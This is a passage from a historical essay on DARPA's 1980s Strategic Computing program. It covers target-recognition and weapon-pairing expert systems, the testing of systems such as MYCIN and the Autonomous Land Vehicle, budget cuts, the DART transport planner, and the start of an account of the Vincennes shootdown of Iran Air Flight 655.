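Sending the aircraft to the depot is the best single pairing, but it leaves the artillery with a radar it can hardly reach, for a total of 9.8. Sending the aircraft to the radar and using the artillery on the depot gives 13.4. A program therefore has to compare whole plans, and the number of plans grows quickly as weapons and targets are added. Eight weapons can be paired one to one with eight targets in 40,320 ways, and twelve with twelve in about 479 million. A computer can discard most of the poor plans early, while an officer under pressure may settle for the obvious pairing.

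Software has an advantage over people here if the percentages and point values are right. If evaluators used the program's own percentages to score its plans against officers' plans, the comparison would unfairly favor the program, because it chose its plans to do well on those numbers.

### Finding targets in pictures

TEMPLAR and BATTLE both needed someone to tell them what the targets were. ADRIES and SCORPIUS were meant to find them.

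ADRIES worked with detailed radar pictures of the ground, too many for intelligence officers to examine in time. DARPA, the army and the air force shared the cost. One component, INTACTS, would screen the pictures for possible military targets. Another, MISTER, would identify each possible target by comparing it with stored models of known objects. Work began in 1983, and by March 1986 the team had a general design and early prototypes of the five main parts.

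SCORPIUS searched aerial and satellite photographs. DARPA, which funded it jointly with the CIA, asked only for proof that a computer could do some of a photo interpreter's work. The developers concentrated on submarines at naval bases and bombers at airfields, which were sensible choices because they are large, come in a few known shapes, and sit in places analysts already know.

INTACTS and MISTER were due in 1991, and DARPA's computing office planned to stop funding SCORPIUS by 1990. Roland and Shiman describe the aims, partners and schedules of both programs as of 1987, but don't say how many objects either one recognized or how often it was wrong. Without those figures, the existence of prototypes is weak evidence of the programs' value.

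Recognition was harder than planning because it started from images. When a ship reported a broken radar, FRESH received a statement that a rule could use. But a computer receives a picture as a grid of brightness values, and the system must identify a tank in those values before it can apply any rule about tanks. Photo interpreters are good at identifying objects in pictures but cannot fully explain how they do it, so a knowledge engineer has little to write down.

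Comparing pictures with stored models avoids some of the interviewing but requires a great deal of computing. A program that stores models of 20 vehicles and checks each one at 72 headings and from five viewing angles would make 7,200 comparisons for every suspicious spot, before allowing for shadows, nets, mud or a tree that hides half the vehicle. This is why ADRIES and SCORPIUS both depended on DARPA's new parallel computers. Screening first, as INTACTS was supposed to do, saves much of the work, but MISTER could never identify a tank that INTACTS had missed.

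Because targets are rare, even an accurate program can also produce mostly false alarms. If a picture is divided into 100,000 patches, ten of which contain tanks, a program that finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one empty patch in 1,000 will produce about 109 alarms, of which about 100 are false. The program could still help an analyst, who would have 109 patches to check instead of 100,000, but a commander who treated each alarm as a tank would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve. Later systems, including those in the Pentagon's Maven program, learned to recognize objects from large numbers of labeled pictures instead of relying on models and rules that people had written.

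### Three meanings of "targeting"

Targeting involves three tasks: recognizing an object, matching weapons to it, and judging whether a strike is lawful and wise. Suppose a satellite photograph shows a bridge. An analyst or a program has to recognize it as a bridge, and a planner has to find an aircraft and a bomb that can destroy it. Someone also has to judge whether to strike it, which requires knowing whether refugees are crossing it or the army will need it later.

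ADRIES and SCORPIUS tried to recognize targets in images, and ANALYST did something similar with sensor reports. KNOBS, TEMPLAR, BATTLE and the artillery planner FIRES(C) mainly matched aircraft or weapons to targets. DARPA and the services did not aim for these systems to judge whether a strike should go ahead. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and not to attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers therefore need to know who is near the target and what destroying it would achieve, and much of that information appears in neither a photograph nor a list of available bombs.

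A matching program still depends on that judgment, because somebody has to supply the point values. If an intelligence officer mistakes a hospital for a headquarters, the program will give it a high value and find an efficient way to destroy it.

An officer using these systems could still make the judgment after seeing the program's output. DARPA's fourth new application, "smart weapons", would have removed that opportunity. In the summer of 1986 the agency hired seven teams to work on an uncrewed aircraft that would fly far behind enemy lines and release bombs, some of which would find their own targets. Because the weapon would identify targets after launch, the people who sent it would have to decide whether the strike was lawful and wise before anyone knew exactly what it would hit.

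## How the systems of the 1980s were tested

An officer who relies on a machine's advice needs evidence that the advice is good. Strategic Computing produced five main kinds of evidence, and the table shows how much each one establishes.

| Evidence | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged demonstration | Lockheed's simulated mission of 1988 | The system can do the task at least once | How often it fails on cases its builders did not choose |
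| Hours saved | FRESH, 15 hours cut to 90 minutes | The work goes faster | Whether the decisions are as good |
| User enthusiasm | The 9th Infantry Division's reviews of ANALYST | People will probably use the system | Whether it misleads them |
| Researchers' progress meetings | Workshops on the self-driving vehicle | Specialists can spot technical trouble early | Whether the system helps anyone outside the laboratory |
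| Trials on live data | The test bed at Pearl Harbor | The system copes with real, messy reports | How it would do in a war |

Tests on live data are the most convincing of these because nobody picks the cases. But even the Pearl Harbor test bed fell short of an operational test, which is a trial run independently of the developer, with real users and realistic conditions. Its officers were helping the developers improve FRESH, and the published accounts mention no independent evaluator.

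Few expert systems of any kind got past informal testing. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the MYCIN book, lists nine stages between a first design and general release. Many systems stopped at the third, in which the builders run informal test cases and ask experts for their opinions. Progress was slow in military work too. AGARD's *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991), the proceedings of a NATO symposium, opens with an American Air Force engineer's review of the papers. He found that many of the systems were still in applied research or laboratory simulation, and that verification and validation methods had to improve before anyone could prove that the technology worked.

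### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The self-driving vehicle in DARPA's 1983 plan became the program's showcase, and its demonstrations eventually displaced much of the research behind it. Roland and Shiman describe this in *Putting SC to Work*, another chapter of their history. In August 1984, DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract to build the Autonomous Land Vehicle. Universities and other companies had separate contracts to develop better vision software, which they expected to test on the vehicle.

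Clint Kelly, the DARPA manager in charge, wanted an ambitious schedule. He asked vision researchers what they could achieve and, he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent". When they objected, he settled for less, but they still thought it was too hard. In late 1984, DARPA added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first planned one, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress.

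The vehicle had to follow a kilometer of fairly straight paved road and was allowed to drive without its camera for up to a quarter of the way. It covered 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, which is slower than most people walk, and used its camera for 870 of those seconds. DARPA claimed that this was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. The run was an achievement, but it gave little evidence of how the vehicle would do on another road or in different light.

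Martin's engineers knew that dirt on the pavement, tree shadows and patches of new asphalt confused the vision system, as did the low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the road surface. The University of Maryland supplied one road-following program that worked only on flat ground and another that handled hills but not curves. A third handled both, but ran too slowly for the vehicle's computers.

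Before the demonstration of June 1986, Martin ran more than 400 tests in two months, including 60 over the whole track. A successful run after that much rehearsal is good evidence about that track but weak evidence about any other. The rehearsals also left university researchers little time to try risky software that might contribute nothing to the next demonstration. Their programs had to be converted to run on Martin's computers, and Martin's staff could not spare the time to help.

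DARPA heard about the conflict early because it held frequent progress meetings, including workshops of up to five days. In July 1985 an observer noted that the universities feared nobody would integrate their work into the vehicle. Participants were franker at these meetings than in a public demonstration, but they still had contracts to protect. One company, for instance, argued for a design that would have put its own software in overall control.

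Partly in response, DARPA paid Carnegie Mellon to build its own test vehicle, a converted van called Navlab. It initially drove at 10 centimeters a second, and researchers could test it without reporters watching any failures.

In the summer of 1987 the larger vehicle became the first to drive itself cross-country on a route it had chosen, avoiding gullies and bushes. In November it reached 20 kilometers an hour on the road and steered around plastic trash cans. A review panel arrived the next day. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin's work but called the program "too much demo-driven" and complained that Martin spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques it could assemble for a show. DARPA dropped the milestones, then canceled the program in April 1988. The first phase had cost more than $13 million.

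Kanade was hardly neutral, since his university was running the rival vehicle, but Roland and Shiman also conclude that the demonstrations stifled new technology instead of advancing it. The demonstrations still had some use, because driving on a real road exposed faults that a laboratory would have missed, such as a camera so heavy that it stripped the gears of its mount whenever the vehicle stopped suddenly. But Martin could have found the same faults in private test runs, where it would have had less reason to avoid anything that might fail.

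### Looking for faults in the rules

One kind of check took less work, because another program could read an expert system's rules and look for faults. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes such a program for ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised doctors on cancer treatment. The program is generally considered the first of its kind. Later tools added more checks. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes one of them, Lockheed's CHECK, which also looked for circular and unreachable rules.

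The frigate readiness system can illustrate the main faults, with a few invented rules:

| Fault | Rules | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | If fuel is below 30 percent, the ship stays in port. If the escort is urgent, the ship sails. | Both rules fire for an urgent escort with 20 percent fuel |
| Redundancy | If the sonar works and its team is complete, the ship can find submarines (0.8). If the sonar team is complete and the sonar works, the ship can find submarines (0.8). | The same evidence counts twice, and the certainty rises from 0.80 to 0.96 |
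| Circularity | If the ship is ready, it is available. If the ship is available, it is ready. | Backward chaining can go around the loop without ever reaching a fact |
| Unreachable rule | If the hull is strengthened against ice, the ship can work in the Arctic. If the ship can work in the Arctic, it can escort the northern convoy. | No question or rule ever establishes the state of the hull, so neither rule can fire |

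ONCOCIN's checker grouped the rules that reached conclusions about the same thing, then listed every combination of their conditions in a table. In one case, the dose of a drug depended on three conditions with two values each, which gave eight combinations. The checker found one conflicting pair of rules, one redundant pair, and two combinations that no rule covered. It then drafted a missing rule and left the dose blank for the cancer specialist to fill in. During development, it suggested several rules that the specialist had overlooked.

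A person still had to review the results. Suwa and colleagues point out that only a contradiction is certain to be an error. An expert may have written two overlapping rules on purpose, and a "missing" rule may concern an impossible case, such as a pregnant man. In *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a survey of North American work, Preece also treats such findings as symptoms to investigate.

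Faults can also arise across long chains of rules, and finding them takes a lot of computing. KB-Reducer, a tool that AT&T began developing in 1987, took 10 hours of computing to check 570 rules. Boeing used a later version on seven of its systems and found a variety of faults. In *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, Preece and Shinghal tried another tool on five rule bases, from NASA, the manufacturer 3M, Bell Canada, Britain's health service and a university. Three of the five were already in use. Preece reports that in such trials the simplest checks, such as looking for a condition that nothing can satisfy, found the most faults.

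None of these tools could have found the frigate system's missing rule on drinking water, because they only combine conditions already in the rules. Preece says they inspect the form of the rules and have no access to knowledge about the real world. Most of the problems the retired pilot found in Lockheed's cockpit displays were omissions of this kind.

Verification also requires a specification to check the system against, and many projects had none. Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert, in *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*, surveyed 70 people, nearly all developers and most in aerospace. Fifty-two percent of the systems had no documented requirements. Three-quarters of the respondents who compared their system's accuracy with their expectations found it lower, and more than 60 percent rated the system below the human expert. Yet 96 percent of those with an opinion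 thought their system at least as reliable as ordinary software. Interviews showed that developers generally tested each rule in isolation, which weakens the case for this confidence because an expert system's conclusions come from rules working together.

Gilstrap argued in *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems* that neither verification nor validation is possible without requirements. Culbert, a NASA specialist, blamed the way people built expert systems more than the technology. He thought a rule-based system with properly documented requirements might be easier to check than a conventional program. This is plausible for finding contradictions and loops, because testers can read the rules, but less so for checking the quality of the advice, because a team can rarely specify good judgment in advance.

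### MYCIN against the specialists

Expert systems were usually validated by comparing their output with the opinions of experts. MYCIN's builders found that such comparisons can easily mislead. In their first two studies, specialists approved of about 75 percent of the program's advice, which disappointed the builders, who wanted 90 percent before using it on patients. But they did not know what score a good doctor would get, and the judges knew they were rating a computer. One judge complained that the program lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

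The third study dealt with both problems. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, describe how it worked:

1. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten varied and difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records.
2. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment that the patient had actually received made a tenth prescription for each case.
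3. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge considered it equivalent to his own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable infection |
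|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65 percent | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 42.5 to 62.5 percent | 3 to 5 of 10 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 60 percent | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5 percent | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45 percent | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30 percent | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN got the highest score, but its lead over the best Stanford specialist was only two ratings out of 80. The study supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists, at least from written summaries, but not that it prescribed better. The medical student's low score shows that the judges could tell weak prescriptions from strong ones.

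Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the small sample of ten cases is the main limitation. *The Problem of Evaluation* later found that two judges picked at random would disagree about a prescription four times in ten. The original target of 90 percent was therefore unrealistic, and no human prescriber came close to it.

A military version of this study would be harder to build. MYCIN's builders used expert opinion as their main standard because a patient can die after the right treatment or recover after the wrong one. But they also had a partial check, since laboratories eventually identified the cause of each infection. Battles have no equivalent check, because historians can see how the chosen plan turned out but not how another would have. Finding qualified judges would also be difficult, since no officer had fought a carrier battle against the Soviet navy. And a summary of the situation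 is a weaker basis for choosing a battle plan than for choosing a drug, because the enemy will respond to the plan.

Senior officers could have rated a program's plans alongside those of several staffs, without knowing who wrote each one, to see whether the program met professional standards. High ratings would not show that its plans would succeed in battle, because officers trained in the same doctrine might all approve the same mistake.

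Preece describes a more modest approach, which the computer scientist John Rushby had suggested. A team may be able to specify what the system must never do, even if nobody can specify the best answer. An air-mission planner, for instance, should never send an aircraft farther than its fuel allows. Evaluators can check thousands of plans against a rule like that without agreeing on which plan is best.

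### Three thousand trials without a failure

Testing every case was impractical. A system with 30 yes-or-no inputs has 2<sup>30</sup> possible cases, or about 1.07 billion. At one test a second, trying them all would take 34 years, and someone would still have to determine the right answer to each one.

Testers can reduce the number of tests by grouping inputs that the system should treat alike and trying one or two from each group. The frigate system treats every fuel level above 60 percent the same, so testing 85 percent also covers 70. But the groups reflect what the designers thought mattered. A ship with clean water and a ship with oil in its tanks would fall into the same group, and a tester who tried only the first would learn nothing about the second.

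The alternative is to draw cases at random from real use and calculate how much a run of successes proves. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance drops to 5 percent after about 3,000 trials:

0.999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 0.05

Testers who see 3,000 successes and no failures can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 successes and no failures. If the test plan allows one failure, they need about 4,700 trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

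MYCIN did not miss a treatable infection in any of its ten test cases, but even if those cases had been a random sample, they would have ruled out only miss rates above about 26 percent. Testing a cockpit adviser on 3,000 simulated half-hour missions would have taken 9,000 hours at the speed of Lockheed's 1988 demonstration, or more than a year of continuous computing. Trials of FRESH were easier to collect, because each new report from a ship could serve as one if someone checked the system's answer.

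The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. This is reasonable for equipment failures, since the way a ship's radar breaks down does not depend on the software's weaknesses, but an enemy can choose cases that the software handles badly. Suppose a program that identifies aircraft fails against one unusual formation, which appears in 1 of every 10,000 exercise trials. The chance that 3,000 trials never include it is about 74 percent, so the program will probably pass. That result is correct for exercises, where the program fails less than once in 1,000 trials. But if an enemy discovers the weakness and flies that formation on every raid, the program will fail every time.

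Parnas argued that nobody could test missile defense realistically before a war. Even a realistic test can go out of date once the enemy learns from the first few battles, so more trials of the same kind don't help much. Having inventive people look for weaknesses is more useful, as long as nobody treats their failure to find one as proof that none exists. Even so, some weaknesses are hard for an enemy to discover from outside, and others take too many resources to exploit.

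### A shared test for speech

DARPA measured progress best in the speech recognition part of Strategic Computing, where it had learned from an earlier failure. In 1971 the agency committed $3 million a year for five years to develop systems that could understand continuous speech. The goal was to recognize 1,000 words from a small group of speakers, with little background noise. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the goal and may have exceeded it. But the National Research Council reports that nobody had worked out the details of the tests at the start, and that some researchers and DARPA managers concluded the program had failed. DARPA ended it without the planned second phase.

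When DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed beforehand on evaluation methods and criteria. The agency then held annual evaluations with the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, using carefully designed tasks and test materials. Speech recognition suits this approach because a recording has a correct transcript. If a system gets one word wrong in a ten-word sentence, its error rate is 10 percent, whichever laboratory built it. Researchers can compare two systems on the same recordings, or this year's system with last year's.

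Groups without DARPA contracts, including AT&T and Cambridge University, also took part. Everyone could see which techniques worked best, and the successful ones spread quickly to other laboratories and into products. Roland and Shiman report that speech recognition met its numerical goals, partly because computers had become faster. Critics argued that the common tests narrowed research, since a laboratory had little reason to pursue an unusual idea that would lower its score for several years. The land vehicle's schedule had also discouraged risk, but a poor score in an annual evaluation did not threaten a program in front of Congress and the press.

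The vision researchers could have used something similar, such as a shared set of road pictures in which people had marked the pavement's edges. After DARPA dropped the vehicle's milestones, many researchers showed more interest in taking its sensor images back to their laboratories than in running experiments on the vehicle.

Some parts of battle management could have been tested the same way. In an army exercise, the umpires know where every unit is, so they could have scored several versions of ANALYST on the same sensor reports. They could not have scored a program's advice on what to do about those units this way, because they would have had no correct answer to compare it with.

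## Why the program lost support and how historians judge it

The most ambitious software in Strategic Computing was an expert-system shell that every application could share. DARPA could score a speech recognizer against a correct transcript, but it had no comparable way to score the shell. Two companies tried to build it, and neither had succeeded by the time DARPA's leaders lost patience with AI in the late 1980s.

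### Two start-ups and one shell

DARPA advertised for expert-system proposals in February 1984 and received fifty. Roland and Shiman report that Ronald Ohlander, who managed the agency's AI research, chose a young consulting firm called Teknowledge to build the shell. Lynn Conway insisted on a second contractor, so he added IntelliCorp, which was a few miles from Teknowledge in northern California. Edward Feigenbaum had helped start both companies.

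IntelliCorp began in 1980 by selling geneticists access to a program that planned gene-cloning experiments. Sales were slow, so in 1983 it brought out a general shell descended from EMYCIN, the Knowledge Engineering Environment, or KEE. In 1984 DARPA agreed to pay about $1.3 million for a much more capable version, which had to:

- reason about several hypothetical situations side by side
- withdraw a conclusion when the facts behind it changed
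- explain how it had reached each result
- plan and schedule its own work
- share results among separate modules through a blackboard
- help people enter new knowledge

Researchers had worked on each of these features, but nobody had combined them all in one program. The frigate readiness system shows why combining them was hard. If the staff wants to compare a plan in which the helicopter can fly with one in which it cannot, the shell has to keep two separate sets of conclusions. If a mechanic then grounds the helicopter, the shell must withdraw every conclusion that depended on it, including results that other modules have already taken from the blackboard, and correct its explanations to match. Each of the six features has to work with every other, which makes fifteen pairs.

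Teknowledge took a different approach with ABE, an environment for joining separate programs, including existing ones in different languages, into one expert system. DARPA budgeted $1.8 million for it over the first two years. Frederick Hayes-Roth, the company's chief scientist, compared ABE to the neocortex, the thin outer layer that organizes the brain's activities. Teknowledge had little money of its own to develop products, and IntelliCorp was only four years old. Roland and Shiman find it remarkable that these were the best proposals DARPA had to choose from.

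Allen Sears, the DARPA manager who supervised both contracts, was a navy pilot turned computer scientist. He seldom visited the companies, but about twice a year he brought his contractors together to report on their progress. They avoided embarrassing one another in front of him, so he looked for other signs of trouble, such as a nervous speaker or a bored audience. This was a reasonable way to spot a failing project, but it could not show how far a shell was from working. Sears recommended second contracts for both companies, and in October 1986 he asked for another $5.4 million for ABE.

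ABE arrived late and incomplete. Hayes-Roth concluded that, at least in the near term, combining diverse components would require intelligence from the developers, which was the labor ABE was meant to save. Teknowledge had also written ABE in LISP, while General Motors, one of the company's main investors, wanted expert systems in C, which was more widely used. The second contract did not let Teknowledge spend DARPA's money on translating ABE into C. According to Hayes-Roth, developers used ABE to prototype CASES, the navy's system for comparing forces, and to model the Pilot's Associate. But Teknowledge could not sell it commercially.

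IntelliCorp got somewhat further. It added hypothetical situations, explanations and better handling of rules to the version of KEE it sold. But Richard Fikes, who led the research, left in October 1987, and the team's last version, World KEE, never became the single shell DARPA wanted. Each researcher worked on one part, and nobody worked on making the parts fit together. Both companies ended up designing custom systems for one customer at a time.

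### Jack Schwartz's review

In the fall of 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office. In an encyclopedia article that year, he had argued that AI had yet to find any general principles by which a system could organize itself. He thought expert systems owed their success to clever programming for narrow tasks. If he was right, an expert system stripped of its subject knowledge to make a shell would lose most of what had made it good.

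Schwartz also objected that AI's methods worked on small problems but failed on large ones. For example, if each additional yes-or-no decision doubles the number of plans to search, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more decisions in the same time, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Researchers need a way to avoid most of the search, and a bigger budget does not guarantee that they will find one. "If you don't have the idea," Schwartz said, "you can't create it by a crash program." He compared the researchers to the doctors of the Chinese emperors, who could not save the emperors' children from diseases that nobody understood, however much they were paid.

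Schwartz questioned the contractors in person. Fikes recalled that each research leader had to stand alone at one end of a hotel dining hall, with Schwartz at the other, and justify the funding in fifteen minutes or less. At Carnegie Mellon, researchers presented three years of measured progress in speech recognition, autonomous driving and language processing. Schwartz told them he saw no new ideas. This was a severe standard, since a speech recognizer that makes fewer mistakes is more useful even if the idea behind it is old. He still raised the speech budget, because that program was making progress toward standard tests. Feigenbaum thought Schwartz treated him fairly.

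Funding for expert systems was due to fall from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990. The budget for AI and robotics together fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. These figures are plans from budget reviews, and actual spending may have differed. Schwartz let the ABE and KEE contracts run but refused to extend them. He also began funding machine learning and neural modeling, which drew on brain research. Today's language models come from that work, but they also needed far more computing power and money than DARPA had in the 1980s.

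The cuts to AI did not last. Robert Simpson, one of the program managers, compiled a list of more than 80 AI systems in operation or at the prototype stage. He persuaded Craig Fields, who had earlier pressed Schwartz to cut deeper, to restore much of the basic AI budget for 1991. Schwartz's successor, Barry Boehm, also put money back into AI, but with more modest aims.

DARPA published no annual report on Strategic Computing after 1988, and Fields, by then the agency's director, did not mention the program by name at the budget hearings of March 1990. Money and attention moved to high-performance computing, which aimed to build very fast machines for scientific and engineering problems. Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, having cost just over $1 billion.

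### Computing power and money

Slow computers held back some systems, such as Lockheed's cockpit adviser in 1988, but they explain only part of the shortfall. Speeds rose enormously during the program. By 1988 the Connection Machine, a computer with about 65,000 simple processors that DARPA had helped to fund, could sustain 2 billion to 10 billion calculations a second on large problems. The extra power improved speech recognition but helped vision much less, because researchers had no method for interpreting images with human speed and accuracy. Many AI programs also worked through a problem one step at a time, so programmers could not easily divide the work among thousands of processors. A faster computer would have done little for ABE or KEE, whose developers were struggling to make the features work together.

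Some insiders blamed a lack of money. At the start of 1986, DARPA's computing offices expected $244.5 million for the year. Congress had already cut military research, and the new Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act then required cuts across the federal budget. President Reagan exempted the Strategic Defense Initiative, so the rest of the Defense Department had to absorb the initiative's share of the cuts.

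| Budget for 1986 | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing offices, all work | $244.5 million | $169.4 million | −31 percent |
| Their Strategic Computing work | $123.5 million | $83.4 million | −32 percent |
| Parallel computers within Strategic Computing | $40.2 million | $24.9 million | −38 percent |
| AI within Strategic Computing | $21.5 million | $19.8 million | −8 percent |

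By late August the overall loss had shrunk to 27 percent. AI lost much less than the rest, and its budget rose to $22.9 million the following year. Funding for expert systems grew from $3.6 million in 1986 to $5.2 million in 1988, and DARPA renewed both shell contracts during the cuts. One observer had warned at the start that Ohlander might have more money than scientists. A lack of money therefore does not explain why the shell failed.

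The cuts did more harm elsewhere. The battle management and self-driving vehicle teams did not get some of the parallel computers they expected. Stephen Squires, who ran the program for those computers, protected the prototype machines. Their budget fell by less than 4 percent, while the budget for general software and programming tools fell by more than half. In 1993 Congress's auditors complained that the software was still too primitive to make such machines useful. Both the cuts and the decision about where to make them probably contributed to that problem.

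### Theory, management and promises

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought AI researchers were attempting the impossible. He argued that intelligent behavior depends on people's sense of what they are, which they can never fully put into words. If he was right, no knowledge engineer could write that sense down as rules. Some leading builders of expert systems later conceded part of his point. Feigenbaum accepted that the first generation of these systems was narrow, brittle and isolated. Hayes-Roth wrote in 1993 that the technology had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

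Speech recognition supports this criticism of written rules, because it met its targets largely by using statistics. The systems of the 1980s estimated how likely a stretch of sound was to represent each of 48 basic speech sounds. They also used records of which words tended to occur together. "Right" and "write" sound identical, but if "turn right" appeared often in those records and "turn write" never did, a system could choose correctly without a rule obtained by interviewing an expert.

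But written rules worked well enough for XCON to configure computers and for FRESH to help assign ships. The theory behind expert systems was wrong mainly as a theory of general intelligence. That error therefore explains the failure of the general-purpose shell better than it explains the faults of narrower systems, since some of those faults came from bad data or careless design.

Roland and Shiman argue that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection". They count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program, none of which lasted. Kahn and Cooper never settled their disagreement about applications, and later managers kept rearranging the work. The application teams could not wait for the new research and had to use existing technology. When Carnegie Mellon later put its third Navlab on the road, the vehicle used a laptop that had not come from Strategic Computing.

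Better management could have prevented some of these failures, but no manager could have connected a general-purpose shell to the Pilot's Associate, because nobody knew how to build such a shell. Roland and Shiman acknowledge this difficulty when they write that the parts of a research program have to be invented and that no plan can connect them beforehand. Their explanation of the failures in the shell and vision work is therefore close to Schwartz's, that the necessary ideas were missing.

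The promises made to win the budget explain why the results looked so poor. The historians agree with Cooper that DARPA needed specific military applications to get the money. Had DARPA promised only better computers and some useful planning aids, it could have claimed a fair degree of success. Instead, members of Congress began to ask for the promised products. In 1988 the House Appropriations Committee recommended ending funds for the Pilot's Associate, partly because it doubted that the system would ever reach the Air Force. Inflated promises can account for that loss of support, but they do not explain why it was technically difficult to make a computer see.

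### The historians' verdict and their records

Roland and Shiman call the program a failure but judge that it probably spent its money "as effectively as any government research program". They count speech recognition, natural language and battle management among its successes, and expert systems and vision as its greatest disappointments. They report that America's lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the decade, but give Strategic Computing only part of the credit.

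Their account also gives a more favorable picture of the Pearl Harbor program. They write that by the late 1980s CASES had joined FRESH in full operation, and the navy was using both extensively. The navy also applied the developers' method, building a basic prototype and improving it in use, to a larger command system. This supports the claim that naval battle management met its aims, although the historians give no measurements of how well CASES performed.

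The program's defenders argue that applications were supposed to pull research forward, and that even an unfinished product could do this. Saul Amarel, who ran the computing office before Schwartz, valued the applications mainly for making separate research projects work toward a common end. By that standard, the gaps that the Pilot's Associate exposed were useful, but researchers still had to fill them. The navy got its planning aids because the technology was nearly ready, whereas the self-driving vehicle needed a vision system that researchers did not know how to build. Roland and Shiman conclude that Kahn had been more realistic than Cooper about this.

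In 1992, DARPA commissioned a history of the program from historians at Duke University, then argued with the university over who would control the findings. A new head of the computing office decided to withdraw support because he thought a favorable history would look like a whitewash and the agency's enemies would use an unfavorable one against it. The historians finished the book without DARPA's money.

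The program's historians never received the full access to records that DARPA had promised. They thought officials could not understand why they wanted certain files, and did not suspect a cover-up. Requests for e-mail mostly met with laughter. The computing office had abandoned many of its records when DARPA moved to another building in the early 1990s. More and better documents came from former employees' garages, attics and basements. When the historians asked a group of participants to name one program document that they could take at face value, nobody could think of any.

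The historians dealt with this by checking documents and interviews against each other. Their book is therefore a good guide to what managers intended and how they disagreed, but a weaker one to how well the systems worked. DARPA had promised them only unclassified documents, so the test results of intelligence projects such as SCORPIUS may be in files they had no chance to see.

### Did DART repay the investment?

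The most striking claim made for DARPA's AI research concerns DART, a tool for planning how to transport a military force. Planners had to decide which ships and aircraft to use, how to load and route them, and where delays would occur. They did most of this by hand over days or weeks, but DART reduced the time to hours and could produce more than one plan. Developers showed officers an early version in July 1990, according to *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*, an encyclopedia article. During the buildup to the Gulf War, the military used DART to plan the move of VII Corps from Germany and elsewhere in Europe to the Persian Gulf.

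There are at least two versions of the claim that DART paid for the research behind it. Roland and Shiman repeat, without naming a source, that its contribution to the war was said to justify everything spent on AI under Strategic Computing. The encyclopedia article makes the much larger claim that by 1995 DART had offset all of DARPA's spending on AI over the previous 30 years. This version also allows several more years for the savings to accumulate. Neither source gives a figure for the savings or explains what was counted.

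A proper calculation would compare the cost of moving the corps with and without DART. It would include planners' hours, wasted flights and half-empty ships, and perhaps the value of troops arriving sooner. Earlier arrival could easily be the largest item, but nobody can price it with much confidence. The corps would have reached the Gulf without DART, though later or at greater cost, so the software cannot be credited with the value of the whole deployment.

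The claim could still be true. DARPA accepts that most of its projects will fail, since one success can pay for many failures, and moving an army is so expensive that a small improvement can save a lot of money. Without the figures, however, the claim is better evidence of DART's reputation than of its financial return.

Boehm chose DART as one of several small, well-defined applications after DARPA had stopped expecting one program to serve every field, so even a large return from DART would not vindicate the general-purpose shell. Like FRESH, DART dealt mainly with friendly forces, whose details planners could check.

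## How people use automated advice that can be wrong

Few officers used the advisory systems of the 1980s in battle, so there is little direct evidence of how well people catch such a system's errors when lives are at stake. Air-defense crews have more experience of relying on computers in that situation. Their computers track aircraft and missiles, help classify them and, in some modes, fire at them. Official investigators have reconstructed several of the worst mistakes. Experimenters have also deliberately given people faulty advice and counted how many followed it.

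### The *Vincennes* and the climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a long-range radar with computers, displays and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. His report, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), draws on tapes of the system's data, so it can compare second by second what the computers held with what the crew reported.

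The airliner climbed steadily from takeoff to 13,500 feet and transmitted a civilian transponder code throughout. Aegis recorded the climb and the code correctly, but the crew came to believe that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving toward them.

The first mistake involved an awkward control. A sailor selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. He checked its identity with a separate device that picked up transponder replies from one small area. That area did not move with the selected aircraft, and he left it near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The inquiry thought the reply he received could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14. Another sailor looked for the flight in the airline timetable but did not find it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of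 War* attributes that failure partly to the dark control room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure.

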